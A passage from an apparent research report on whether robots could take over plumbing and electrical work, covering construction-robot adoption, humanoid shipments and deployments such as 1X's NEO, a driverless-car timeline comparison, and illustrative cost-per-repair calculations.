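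The sample may also have been only 31 companies, since every percentage in the detailed summary corresponds to a whole number out of 31 (14 of 31 is 45%, and 11 of 31 is 35%). If so, the 16% who used robots regularly were five companies. Contractors who agree to answer questions about robots are probably also more interested in them than the average plumbing firm.

Building Design+Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* conflicts with the 29% figure for 2025. It reported that the share of firms using robots fell from 65% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, though the remaining users had moved from trials to more serious use. The Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment* estimates that US construction companies spent $26 million on robots in 2021 and $599 million in 2022. Even this 23-fold difference is not statistically significant, so the estimates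 are too imprecise to show a trend.

Robots have probably gone from rare to fairly familiar among large, technology-minded contractors, though regular use still seems uncommon. Some of the experts interviewed for *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots* (2023) had never seen a robot in use on a site and believed that companies kept them for showcases.

### Why adoption has been slow, and whether general-purpose robots would help

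Building sites differ, sometimes in ways that are hard to foresee. On its first job, Raise's robot was too tall for the hoist, the temporary elevator that carries people and materials up the building, so the crew had to fold its arm by hand. The first nine deliveries came on flatbed trucks, but the tenth was due to come in a closed truck with too little headroom. Finding another truck delayed the crew by two hours. The seventh job, a retrofit in the Los Angeles area, came with a digital model full of overlapping shapes. The robot's software could not process it, and the work started two days late.

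General-purpose robots could solve many of these problems. A robot about the size of a person fits into the hoist, and one that can see and interpret a room should notice when a wall isn't where the building model shows it. The tests in unfamiliar homes suggest that robots can already cope with some such variation. But those robots were moving toys and dishes, whereas a robot that drills in the wrong place can cut through a cable. A general-purpose robot would also need to recognise when to stop and ask for help, which the Jaibot in Dubai could not do.

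Set-up takes time partly because robots can't easily find their own way around, so it should get faster as they improve at this. A robot that could walk in, read the drawings and start drilling would avoid much of the preparation that slowed HP's printer. It would still have to wait for approved drawings and for other trades to clear the floor, as people do. But it could carry pipes or sweep up while it waited, which a drilling robot can't do.

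Construction firms also have little money to experiment with. The industry has many small companies and spends less than 1% of its revenue on information technology, according to the construction economist de Valence (2021). Clients often choose the cheapest bid over innovation, according to *Evaluation of an Autonomous Driving Dumper using a Robot Evaluation Framework* (2025). Sewall, an industry figure, said in Building Design+Construction in 2024 that many small and mid-sized contractors could not afford robots' up-front costs, and that large parts of the industry made little use of the digital models most robots need. Robot makers have responded by renting out their machines or selling finished work by the square foot.

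General-purpose robots could make a large difference to small firms. A four-person electrical firm may need a ceiling drill for only a few weeks a year, but it could use a capable general-purpose robot every day, and an expensive machine is easier to pay for if it is in regular use. The price still has to fall far enough, and firms would still have to settle who pays for the robot's mistakes. Sewall said that contractors considering layout robots soon ask who "owns the layout", meaning who is responsible if a line is in the wrong place. They would ask the same about a robot that wires a fuse box, where a mistake could be more serious.

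The most basic limitation is that each machine does only one step. Suppose marking and drilling take up 15% of the hours needed to install a building's pipes. Even if robots did both instantly and for free, 85% of the labour would remain. To automate the other steps, the contractor would need a different machine for each and would have to get them all up to the right floor. A general-purpose robot that could do those steps would remove this limitation, but hanging pipe and pulling cable through walls are harder than drilling, which is partly why nobody sells a successful robot for them.

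The consultancy McKinsey expects humanoids on building sites to start with simple, repetitive jobs too, such as preparing tools, unloading trucks and painting walls. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* lists pulling wires and installing pipes in tight spaces among the tasks that humanoids might help with in ten or more years, under human supervision. That puts humanoid help with new pipework in the mid-2030s at the earliest. Large-scale use of humanoids in construction may also be a decade away, according to the article, though recent advances could bring it forward. The article does not cover repairs in people's homes.

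### Moving pipes and wires into a factory

Contractors can avoid many of these difficulties by making parts of the building off site. A factory can make a complete bathroom, with pipes, wires and tiles installed, which a crane then lifts into the building. Hospitals and data centres often use steel racks that arrive with pipes, ducts and cable trays attached. Plumbers and electricians then only have to connect these parts to the rest of the building.

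Fitting a shut-off valve is difficult for a robot under a sink but fairly ordinary for an industrial robot on an assembly line, where the valve is at waist height under good lights, with nothing else in the cabinet and no corroded nut to remove. McKinsey points out that most automation in construction is already in factories that make walls, floors and beams. *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry* (2021) reports that researchers in Hong Kong identified eleven factors that would shape the future use of construction robots, including the scale of prefabrication.

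Prefabrication can reduce the demand for plumbers on building sites even without robots, because a factory can split the work into small tasks and train people for each one. A forecast that counts only robots would miss this change. However, prefabrication is not certain to spread. Katerra, an American company that raised around $2 billion to make buildings in factories, went bankrupt in 2021. Factories need a steady flow of similar orders to cover their fixed costs, and construction is prone to booms and slumps.

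Service work can't move to a factory, because the building is already standing. A worker can replace a faulty pump or boiler, and manufacturers can make this easier with plug-in connections, but somebody still has to find the fault, reach it and connect the new part to the existing system. The bad digital model in Los Angeles came from a retrofit, and most old houses have no digital model at all.

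Standard designs could make future repairs easier for robots, as Krishnaswamy suggested, but the housing stock changes slowly. The United States adds roughly 1% to its stock each year, so even if every new home from 2027 had pipes and wires that a robot could easily reach, more than four-fifths of American homes in 2045 would still lack them.

### Will specialised machines change the trades before humanoids do?

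Robots are already used on new buildings, though only to a limited extent. Contractors pay for machines that drill and print, while humanoids on building sites are mostly at the trial stage. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, reports that small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success, but that this is starting to change, with SoftBank backing a $200 million investment in Gravis Robotics, which automates excavators. A self-driving excavator is still a specialised machine, and digging trenches is one of the few parts of laying pipe where a robot can save many hours at once.

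The case for redesigned parts may be even stronger. Canvas saved time largely by applying the compound differently, and sewer linings removed the need to dig. Plumbers already make many joints without solder or a flame by using press fittings, which a handheld power tool squeezes onto the pipe. Such a part can spread quickly because a plumber can buy one for a single job, it needs no digital model or operator, and it works equally well in old and new houses.

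The argument is weaker for household repairs. Specialised robots are worth their cost when the same operation comes up hundreds of times in one place, but a repair call may involve six different operations, once each. A van can't carry a separate robot for each. If robots ever do most of this work, they will probably have to be general-purpose, though they could use specialised tools.

General-purpose robots could also overtake specialised ones on building sites if they improve as fast as their makers hope. Hilti had to update its ceiling-drilling robot before it could drill walls, whereas a general-purpose robot might learn to do so from a few demonstrations. A contractor who expects such robots by 2030 has a reason not to buy a dedicated drilling robot now, but much less reason not to rent one for a month.

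## Robots in homes and the first humanoid deployments

Home robots, and the humanoids that companies have started putting in shops, warehouses and living rooms, are better evidence than drilling robots of how well robots work in places laid out for people. A contractor can clear the floor and prepare a digital plan before a drilling robot arrives, but a household with a leak is unlikely to do either.

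### Two decades of robot vacuums

Electrolux, a Swedish appliance maker, began selling a robot vacuum in 2001. The American company iRobot released the much cheaper Roomba in 2002 and has since sold more than 50 million robots. Homes are now by far the largest market for robots by number. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mostly for household jobs (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Factories installed only about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 (Kitson, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026).

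Vacuuming suits a robot unusually well. The machine stays on the floor, pushes only lightly on what it touches, and can go over the same patch several times. If it gets stuck under a sofa, it stops until someone pulls it out. The first Roombas picked up most of the dirt without a map.

In the two decades since, manufacturers have mostly made these robots better at cleaning floors. They added maps, cameras that spot stray cables, mops, and docks that empty the dust bin. Robots that mow lawns or clean pools are separate machines. The Chinese company Roborock did not start selling a vacuum with an arm, which can pick up a sock, until 2025. Tens of millions of sales therefore did little to turn a specialised robot into a general-purpose one. Vacuums without arms can record the layout of thousands of living rooms, but they produce no data on how to lift a plate.

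### Who is buying humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 vary widely. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research estimated 16,000, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and IDC (2026) gave more than 18,000. The robotics federation counted only about 7,000 because it leaves out humanoids under 140 centimetres tall and those meant for research or entertainment. The height limit excludes Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling models. For Unitree alone, Omdia counted 4,200 robots, while CGTN (2026) reported the company's own figure of more than 5,500.

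Humanoid robot shipments have risen quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that another 16,000 or more in the third quarter brought the total above 38,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's first-half figure as close to 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months, which is hard to reconcile with either of the other first-half counts.

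Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count. The American companies that feature most in forecasts are much smaller producers. Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

Most of the robots do work that gives little evidence about whether robots could do plumbing. In Counterpoint's first-half figures, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and about 19% guided or served visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. The third quarter's growth came mostly from parks, shops and other public venues, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

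Other analysts see more industrial use. Smart Analytics Global estimated that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of first-half shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. "Commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers, which would explain much of the difference between the estimates. An HSBC analyst estimated that factories account for about half of Chinese demand, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), but a robot in a factory may be there for a trial or to record data.

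The estimates for 2025 agree more closely. IDC estimated that more than 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, which leaves fewer than about 2,700 for everything else. Nexithon Technologies reported that Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, also thought the number actually working was in the low thousands.

Many buyers aren't looking for a quick return. Fortune reported in June 2026 that company and university laboratories were buying humanoids for research, and that many Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, for use in power plants, data centres and entertainment. A state firm may buy robots partly to support the industry. IDC forecasts that annual shipments will pass 510,000 by 2030. Even if that is right, growth on that scale would mean little for repair work if most of the robots were used for entertainment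 or giving directions.

### Measured work in warehouses and factories

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility, has one of the longest records of paid work. It has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, since 2024. Nexithon Technologies notes that neither company has published how many hours this took. Agility lists three robots at GXO. Depending on when in 2024 the work began, 100,000 totes over 22 to 34 months is about 100 to 150 a day for the whole site, which a person lifting one a minute would finish in about two hours.

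The true rate may well be higher, because "more than 100,000" could be an old milestone and the robots may not have worked every day. Agility reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task", which leaves out any time the robots spent waiting for help. It reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, roughly what 33 full-time employees work in a year.

GXO has agreed to put Agility's Digit robots in two more warehouses from early 2027, and a repeat order is better evidence than a video. But GXO's chief executive said the company hadn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, about what five or six American plumbers on median pay earn in six months.

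A robot can work quickly when the same part arrives in the same position all day. Nexithon Technologies reports that in a factory trial, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one about every 12.6 seconds. On a seat-belt component, it cut the time per cycle from 18 seconds to 12.9.

Figure has shown its humanoid sorting parcels in an uncut, hour-long video. According to Epoch AI, the robot was more than 95% accurate but about four times slower than an average worker. Parcels vary more than seat-belt parts but much less than the contents of a kitchen cabinet.

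### Dyna's towels

Dyna Robotics, whose robot folded napkins for 24 hours in the test described earlier, also has paying customers. Epoch AI reports that at Monster Laundry, Dyna's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. In the napkin test, the robot folded about 850 a day. At that rate, one robot would fold only about 77,000 in 90 days, so Dyna must have used several robots or made them considerably faster.

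The robot isn't a humanoid and doesn't need to be, because the towels come to it. They are nearly identical, and a badly folded one wastes a few seconds. At a 99% pass rate, about 2,000 towels would have failed the check over the three months, which a laundry can evidently accept. A plumber who makes 1,000 visits a year and leaves a bad joint on 1% of them would cause ten leaks a year, and would probably not stay in business.

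Dyna's deployment shows that a robot can earn money from a learned skill well before it is general-purpose. The nearest equivalent in the trades would be a robot at a bench that assembles the same valve and fittings all day for a plumber to install.

Loki Robotics' wheeled cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months by the time of Epoch AI's review. One took a bag of rubbish out of a building by lift. The robots moved at roughly a tenth of a person's speed, and Loki said that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

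### 1X's NEO

1X's NEO is the clearest attempt so far to sell a general-purpose humanoid to households. The company opened orders in October 2025 for the robot, which is 5 feet 6 inches tall and costs $20,000 or $499 a month (Coacci, 2025, *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation*). Customers would schedule chores in an app. At the time, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot's every move, but the company expected it to do most household tasks by itself in 2026.

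NEO wasn't allowed to handle anything hot, heavy or sharp, and households with young children couldn't join the early programme. These restrictions are sensible for a new machine, but they exclude a good deal of repair work. In the valve job, NEO could clear the cabinet and perhaps turn off the water, but it wouldn't be allowed to saw through the old brass ring. Nor could it solder a pipe or lift out a water heater.

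In the only independent test at launch, a Wall Street Journal reporter asked NEO to fetch water from a fridge, load a dishwasher and fold a sweater. It fetched the water but struggled with the sweater. A person was controlling the robot, so better AI alone might not have helped much. The problem was presumably the robot's hands, or how little the operator could see and feel. For the same reasons, an experienced plumber controlling the robot through the headset would probably have failed to replace the valve.

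1X has since given NEO new hands. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reported that they have tactile sensing, force control and some water resistance, but thought that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. The company has also changed how NEO learns. Its "world model" starts from a network trained to generate video and works out the robot's movements from that. In a press release, 1X said that NEO could now generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios", but it gave no success rate.

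Deliveries to the public have been slow. 1X's first year of production sold out within five days, The Robot Report noted, though a customer could reserve a robot with a refundable $200 deposit. The company then opened a factory in Hayward, California, with capacity for 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The first robots went to the company's own research and to employees' homes. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, chief executive Bernt Børnich wrote that this testing would continue until the product was ready for a general audience.

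In July 2026, Mielnik still expected the first American homes to receive NEO at the end of the year, initially controlled by operators (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). In late October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as on sale but run by an operator in a headset. It is unclear how many customers had received one by early December, and no independent reviewer seems to have published a test of a delivered NEO working alone. The forecast that NEO would do most chores by itself in 2026 looks wrong, or at best unproven.

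Remote help might still make a useful product. Notebookcheck reports that customers can schedule a 1X expert for tasks that NEO can't do, but that the company hasn't specified which tasks. Some Reddit users dislike the idea of a stranger looking around their home through the robot's cameras. Each session also produces training data, which gives 1X a second reason to use operators. Børnich told the Journal that the company couldn't improve the product without customers' data.

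How much labour this saves depends on how often the operator has to take over. If a robot needs an operator the whole time, the only saving is the journey. If it needs one for a tenth of the time, one operator could look after somewhat fewer than ten robots, because two will sometimes need help at once. Even constant remote control could be worthwhile for a plumber who spends a third of the day driving, if the robot was already in the house and had hands good enough for the job.

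### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a robot that worked in demonstrations long before most people could use it. Google began its project, now called Waymo, in 2009. The main steps since then are below, with rough equivalents for repair robots.

| Year | What the cars did | Years since 2010 | Equivalent for a repair robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over | 0 | Replaces valves in real kitchens with a plumber standing by |
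| 2015 | A blind man rode alone in a Google car in Austin | 5 | Completes one repair in a stranger's house with nobody else there |
| 2020 | Waymo opened a paid service without drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area | 10 | A firm sells unattended repairs in one city |
| 2025 | Waymo carried paying passengers in five metropolitan areas | 15 | Firms sell them in several cities |

By spring 2026 Waymo had reached about ten American cities and was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. The Chinese company Baidu also runs large driverless services. In March, Epoch AI described self-driving cars as widely deployed, though still limited to certain areas and sometimes monitored by people. Once the service worked in one place, it spread faster than its first ten years suggested.

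In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. A bad enough accident in a customer's house could end a repair robot company's business in the same way.

If the first convincing video of a robot replacing a valve came in 2028 and repair followed the same timetable as driverless cars, a firm would sell unattended repairs in one city in 2038 and in five by 2043. Halving the intervals would move those dates to 2033 and about 2036. The starting point matters as much as the speed. If the blind passenger's ride in 2015 counts as the first convincing demonstration, driverless cars took five years to reach a public service instead of ten.

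### How repair differs from driving

A repair robot has some large advantages over a self-driving car. It can take all afternoon over a job, while a car may have to react in half a second. With the water off, it can also stop and ask for help, whereas a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Amazon's Vulcan robot already asks for help when it can't handle an item in a warehouse.

It is also much easier to measure whether a repair robot works. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident of doing better than that, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. The valve test described earlier would take only about 3,000 faultless repairs in a row.

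Other differences make driving easier to automate than repair work. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, while a plumber's work is largely pushing, twisting and pulling them. Roads have legally required standard signs and lane markings, but a robot has no comparable guide to what lies behind a kitchen wall. Waymo can map a street once and use the map for thousands of trips. A repair robot might visit a house once in five years, so it would have to learn its surroundings almost from scratch each time.

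Remote help also works better for cars than for repair robots. Waymo's staff mostly answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car continues to drive itself. When a robot can't loosen a nut, the remote helper has to judge how much more force the pipe can take, which is hard to do over video.

Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that stops after removing the old valve leaves the household without water, and stopping halfway through wiring a fuse box may leave a worse problem. A bad joint may also drip unnoticed inside a wall for weeks, whereas a car usually detects a collision at once. The advantages are greatest for small jobs where the robot can shut off the supply and check the result, and smallest for gas and electrical work.

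### What a slow past says about robots that learn

Robot vacuums took more than twenty years to get an arm, largely because each new function required engineers to design more hardware and write more software. A robot with hands and a vision-language-action model can gain a function by training on new data. Nvidia's model learned short tasks from five demonstrations each, which no Roomba could do. The history of robot vacuums is therefore decent evidence about specialised machines but weak evidence about how quickly a general-purpose robot will add tasks.

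The record of driverless cars is harder to dismiss, because they also use machine learning. Waymo had plenty of money and good engineers, and still needed ten years to get from an impressive demonstration to a public service in one area. Its experience shows that a robot can do a task well on most attempts and still be years away from doing it unsupervised. Anyone who expects a gap of only two years between a repair robot's first good video and its first unattended job should explain why repair robots would develop faster than driverless cars did.

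Home robots may take less time to deploy than Waymo's cars did. Waymo spent much of its time finding and handling unusual events, and a model with broad knowledge of the world may cope with many such events without having seen them before. AI also writes software far faster than Google's engineers could in 2010. But AI can only partly speed up testing, getting permits and building a fleet.

Driverless cars are a single slow case, and people tend to choose them for this comparison because they were late, so they can't establish a general rule. Chatbots would suggest almost no delay, since ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within roughly two months of its release. Repair robots should fall somewhere between the two. Like chatbots, they can all receive a new skill overnight, but manufacturers have to build each robot first, and a robot's mistakes can cause physical damage such as a flooded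 kitchen.

Humanoids already sold could shorten the last stage. If a company released software for simple repairs, people who already owned suitable robots could use it without waiting for new ones to be built. Most of the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 probably aren't suitable, because robots built for uses such as dancing don't need fingers that can hold a wrench.

Robots that learn are starting to build their own record, but Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes and NEO's continuing dependence on operators are too little to establish a trend. The most useful addition would be monthly figures for the share of NEO's working time that operators spend in control. If that share fell from nearly all to a tenth within a year, the driverless-car timetable would look much too slow for household robots. If it were still half in 2028, the timetable would look about right, or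 even optimistic.

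## What robots cost and when they would undercut a tradesperson

Customers would still hire a plumber if a robot could replace a valve without an operator but cost more per repair. The purchase price is the easiest part of that cost to find, and it is already low for some humanoids. The cost of a repair that goes wrong is harder to estimate and probably matters more.

### Prices in 2026

Unitree, which sells the cheapest humanoids, cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) in June, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The new price is less than the median American plumber earns in a month. A profile of Unitree on the Chinese site ifeng reported in August that the base version of the larger G1 had fallen from 99,000 to 85,000 yuan.

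Buyers usually pay more than these starting prices. Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 for 868 million yuan, according to 陈 (2026), in *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*. The average price was about 166,000 yuan, nearly twice the G1's current base price. The direct customers were mainly technology companies, research institutes and universities, which tend to want versions they can program. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, put the G1's pre-tax price at $27,300, down from over $50,000 in 12 to 18 months. They had also heard of deals well under $20,000.

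| Robot | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | About $4,300 (June 2026) | List price in China, basic version |
| Unitree G1 | About $12,400 (August 2026) | List price in China, basic version |
| Unitree G1 | $27,300 (June 2026) | Analysts' figure, before tax |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 (October 2026) | List price |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month (2026) | Advance-order price |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000, for delivery in 2028 or later | Company projection |
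| Figure | About $1,000 a month | Reported rent |
| Agility Digit, next version | Over $300,000 each (2026) | Average across multi-year orders |
| Tesla Optimus | Under $20,000 | Target for the cost of making it |

The H2 and Voxel prices come from *Media Monitor* (2026). Hale (2026) confirms in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* that NEO still costs what it did when orders opened. Figure publishes no price, but Sacra's *Low-Cost Chinese Humanoids Force Software Focus* reports the rent for its robots. In *The $15 billion bet*, Buntz (2025) estimates that Figure's first model costs $30,000 to $150,000. Goldman Sachs published the same range in 2024 for humanoids in general, so it is probably not much of a guide to Figure's price. Elon Musk's target price for Optimus assumes Tesla builds a million a year, and Tesla has not announced an actual price.

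The Digit figure differs most from the others and is perhaps the most informative. 陈 reports that Agility has orders for about 1,000 of its next robots, worth more than $300 million over several years, which presumably includes software and servicing. Companies that want a humanoid to do a job have therefore agreed to pay roughly 70 times the price of an R1 per robot.

The cheapest models aren't suited to using tools. The basic R1 and G1 come without working fingers, and Voxel will have simple grippers that only open and close. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the first G1s could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for a few seconds, or 2 to 3 kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, before their motors overheated. They then needed half an hour to an hour to cool. A medium-sized steel pipe wrench weighs about 1.5 kilograms, and pulling on it adds to the load. Unitree has since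 improved the motors and added cooling, but Knuhtsen and colleagues had no endurance data to check how much this helped.

NEO's specifications look more suitable. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, lists the maker's figures of 22 powered movements in each hand and a load of 8 kilograms per arm. But 1X's safety rules at launch kept NEO away from anything hot, heavy or sharp, which includes most of a plumber's tools.

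American buyers may also have fewer cheap robots to choose from. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve equipment that uses radio, stopped approving new models of advanced robots built abroad, with some exceptions. According to the listing document for Unitree's August stock market debut, the R1, G1 and H2 already had approval and can stay on sale. A future Unitree model with hands good enough for plumbing would need an exemption.

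### What the parts cost

Unitree's low prices don't seem to come from selling at a loss. 龙's *SemiAnalysis深度研报* reports Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate that the G1's parts cost $8,976, about a third of its $27,300 price. Unitree's own accounts show a similar cost of 62,200 yuan per humanoid, or about $9,000, for the first nine months of 2025, according to 虎嗅's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026). The company's figure averages several models, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes the outside estimate more believable.

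Investment banks have estimated the cost of parts for larger and more capable robots. Morgan Stanley estimated that parts for the second-generation Optimus cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Bank of America estimated that parts for a typical humanoid, most of them Chinese, cost $35,000 at the end of 2025, and expected this to fall to between $13,000 and $17,000 between 2030 and 2035. Goldman Sachs found that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen from between $50,000 and $250,000 to between $30,000 and $150,000 in one year. That was a drop of about 40%, when its analysts had expected 15% to 20%.

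These estimates leave out assembly, research, sales and profit, which a customer also pays for. They also depend heavily on where the parts come from. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimated that an identical industrial arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. A country that shuts out Chinese robots could therefore wait years longer for a cheap robot plumber than one that lets them in, even if both have the same AI.

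### How fast prices could fall

An experience curve is the pattern in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. That percentage is the learning rate, *L*. If a robot costs *C*₀ when factories have made *x*₀ of them, then after *x* of them the cost is

*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *L*)^log₂(*x*/*x*₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Suppose a humanoid with hands good enough for plumbing costs $130,000 to build once 1,000 have been made, and its price follows its cost. That $130,000 is close to Morgan Stanley's figure for an Optimus without Chinese parts.

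| Total made | Price at a 10% learning rate | Price at a 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| 10,000 | $92,000 | $62,000 |
| 100,000 | $65,000 | $30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $45,000 | $14,000 |

A modest difference in the learning rate greatly changes how many robots manufacturers must build before the price falls to $20,000. They would need to build about 335,000 at the faster rate and about 223 million at the slower one.

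Robot dogs are an encouraging precedent. Unitree charged $45,000 for its first in 2018 and now charges between $1,600 and $2,800 for its cheapest, a fall of at least 94%, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Some of that fall came from designing a smaller, simpler dog rather than learning to make the original more cheaply. Unitree's costs have fallen less steeply than its prices. According to 虎嗅, the cost of making a robot dog fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, and the cost of making a humanoid fell only 15%. Unitree's humanoid shipments grew about tenfold in 2025 alone, so a 15% fall looks too small for a 20% learning rate, although changes in the mix of models make the comparison rough.

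Prices can also fall without manufacturers learning to build robots for less. A company that sells $9,000 worth of parts for $27,300 could halve its price and still cover the cost of the parts. Unitree warns investors in its listing document that weaker demand for rented robots could start a price war. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030, and they may have been predicting a price war as much as an advance in engineering.

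### The cost of an hour's work

A robot's hourly cost is its purchase price divided by the hours it works before it wears out, plus the hourly cost of maintenance, electricity and supervision. If a robot lasts 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, the purchase price comes to $3.33 an hour for a $20,000 robot and $21.67 an hour for a $130,000 robot.

The other inputs in the table below are illustrative. Maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price a year. NEO's 842-watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, so the robot uses about a fifth of a kilowatt-hour each hour, which costs about four cents. One remote supervisor with a plumber's skills looks after ten robots and costs $43 an hour, the median wage of about $30 plus payroll taxes and benefits.

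| Cost per hour | $20,000 robot | $130,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $3.33 | $21.67 |
| Maintenance | $1.00 | $6.50 |
| Electricity | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Share of a supervisor | $4.30 | $4.30 |
| Total | $8.67 | $32.51 |

Per hour of work, the cheap robot costs a fifth of what the plumber's employer pays, and the expensive one about three-quarters. Rents for today's robots are in a similar range. At 160 hours a month, NEO's subscription comes to $3.12 an hour and Figure's reported rent to $6.25. Agility's orders come to $50 an hour if each robot works 6,000 hours, though a warehouse robot may work much longer than that.

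The robot's working life is the least certain number in this calculation. In October, Musk said the problems Tesla still had to solve included robots wearing out after a month. A $20,000 robot that worked around the clock for a month, or about 720 hours, would cost about $28 an hour before maintenance.

In *Humanoidization* (Bartneck and Allan, 2024), Bruce MacDonald, an engineering professor at the University of Auckland, says that installing and programming a robot has often cost as much as buying it. Including that cost would double the figure in the first row of the table. A robot that learns from a few demonstrations should need less programming, and a firm could spread the programming cost over every robot that runs the same software.

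Customers pay much more than the plumber's wage. Consumer price guides such as Angi's give rough ranges of $45 to $200 an hour for a plumber and $50 to $130 for an electrician, often with a minimum charge for the visit. The difference covers the van, insurance, the person who answers the phone, the hours spent driving or waiting for work, and the owner's profit. A firm with robots would still have most of those expenses, so using a robot that costs $8.67 an hour would not cut a plumber's $150 hourly price by 94%.

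### The cost of a finished repair

A customer wants a valve that doesn't leak, and doesn't care how many hours it takes to fit as long as the water comes back on. The cost per finished job is

*J* = *r*(*kt* + *d*) + (*w*/*n*)*kt* + *v* + *fD*

Here *r* is the robot's hourly cost without supervision, *t* is the time a plumber would need, and *k* is how many times slower the robot is. Travel takes *d* hours. A supervisor costs *w* an hour and oversees *n* robots, the van costs *v* per visit, and a share *f* of jobs fail, each costing *D* on average.

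Suppose a plumber needs an hour and a half to replace the valve and half an hour to travel, the van costs $20, and the robot works at a third of the plumber's speed. The robot fails on one job in ten and the plumber on one in a hundred, and each failure costs $2,000 in water damage and return visits. These numbers are all illustrative, and the robot's failure rate is optimistic, because the home robots in the laboratory experiments failed much more often than that on most new tasks.

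| Cost per valve replaced | Plumber | $20,000 robot | $130,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's or robot's time | $86 | $22 | $141 |
| Supervisor | None | $19 | $19 |
| Van | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Failures | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $126 | $261 | $380 |

Using the cheap robot costs $261, twice as much as the plumber, and making the machine free would save only about $17 of that. Failures cost nine times as much as the robot's time. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the result.

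| Change to the $20,000 robot | Cost per valve replaced |
|---|---|
| None | $261 |
| One job in a hundred fails | $81 |
| One in ten fails, but always safely, and a plumber finishes the job | $74 |
| As fast as a plumber | $235 |
| Ten times slower than a plumber | $352 |
| Costs $130,000 | $380 |
| Wears out after 720 hours | $383 |
| Needs a supervisor of its own | $435 |

The cost of failure matters most, and it depends on how the robot fails as well as how often. If the robot always stops before it does any damage, and the firm then sends a plumber for $126, a 10% failure rate adds only about $13 to the average job. Even if the robot failed on 44% of jobs, the share of household tasks that Figure's robot failed to complete in unfamiliar homes, the average would be $117, slightly less than the plumber alone, though customers might want a discount for the delay. A firm should therefore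 prefer a robot that often stops and calls for help to one that calls less often but floods one kitchen in twenty.

At a 1% failure rate, the cheap robot undercuts the plumber only if each supervisor oversees at least four robots. Paying a plumber to steer one robot remotely for four and a half hours costs more than paying one to drive over and do the job. The calculation also assumes that the van drives itself. If someone has to take the robot to the house and wait for it, that person's five hours cost $215, and it would be simpler to have them do the repair.

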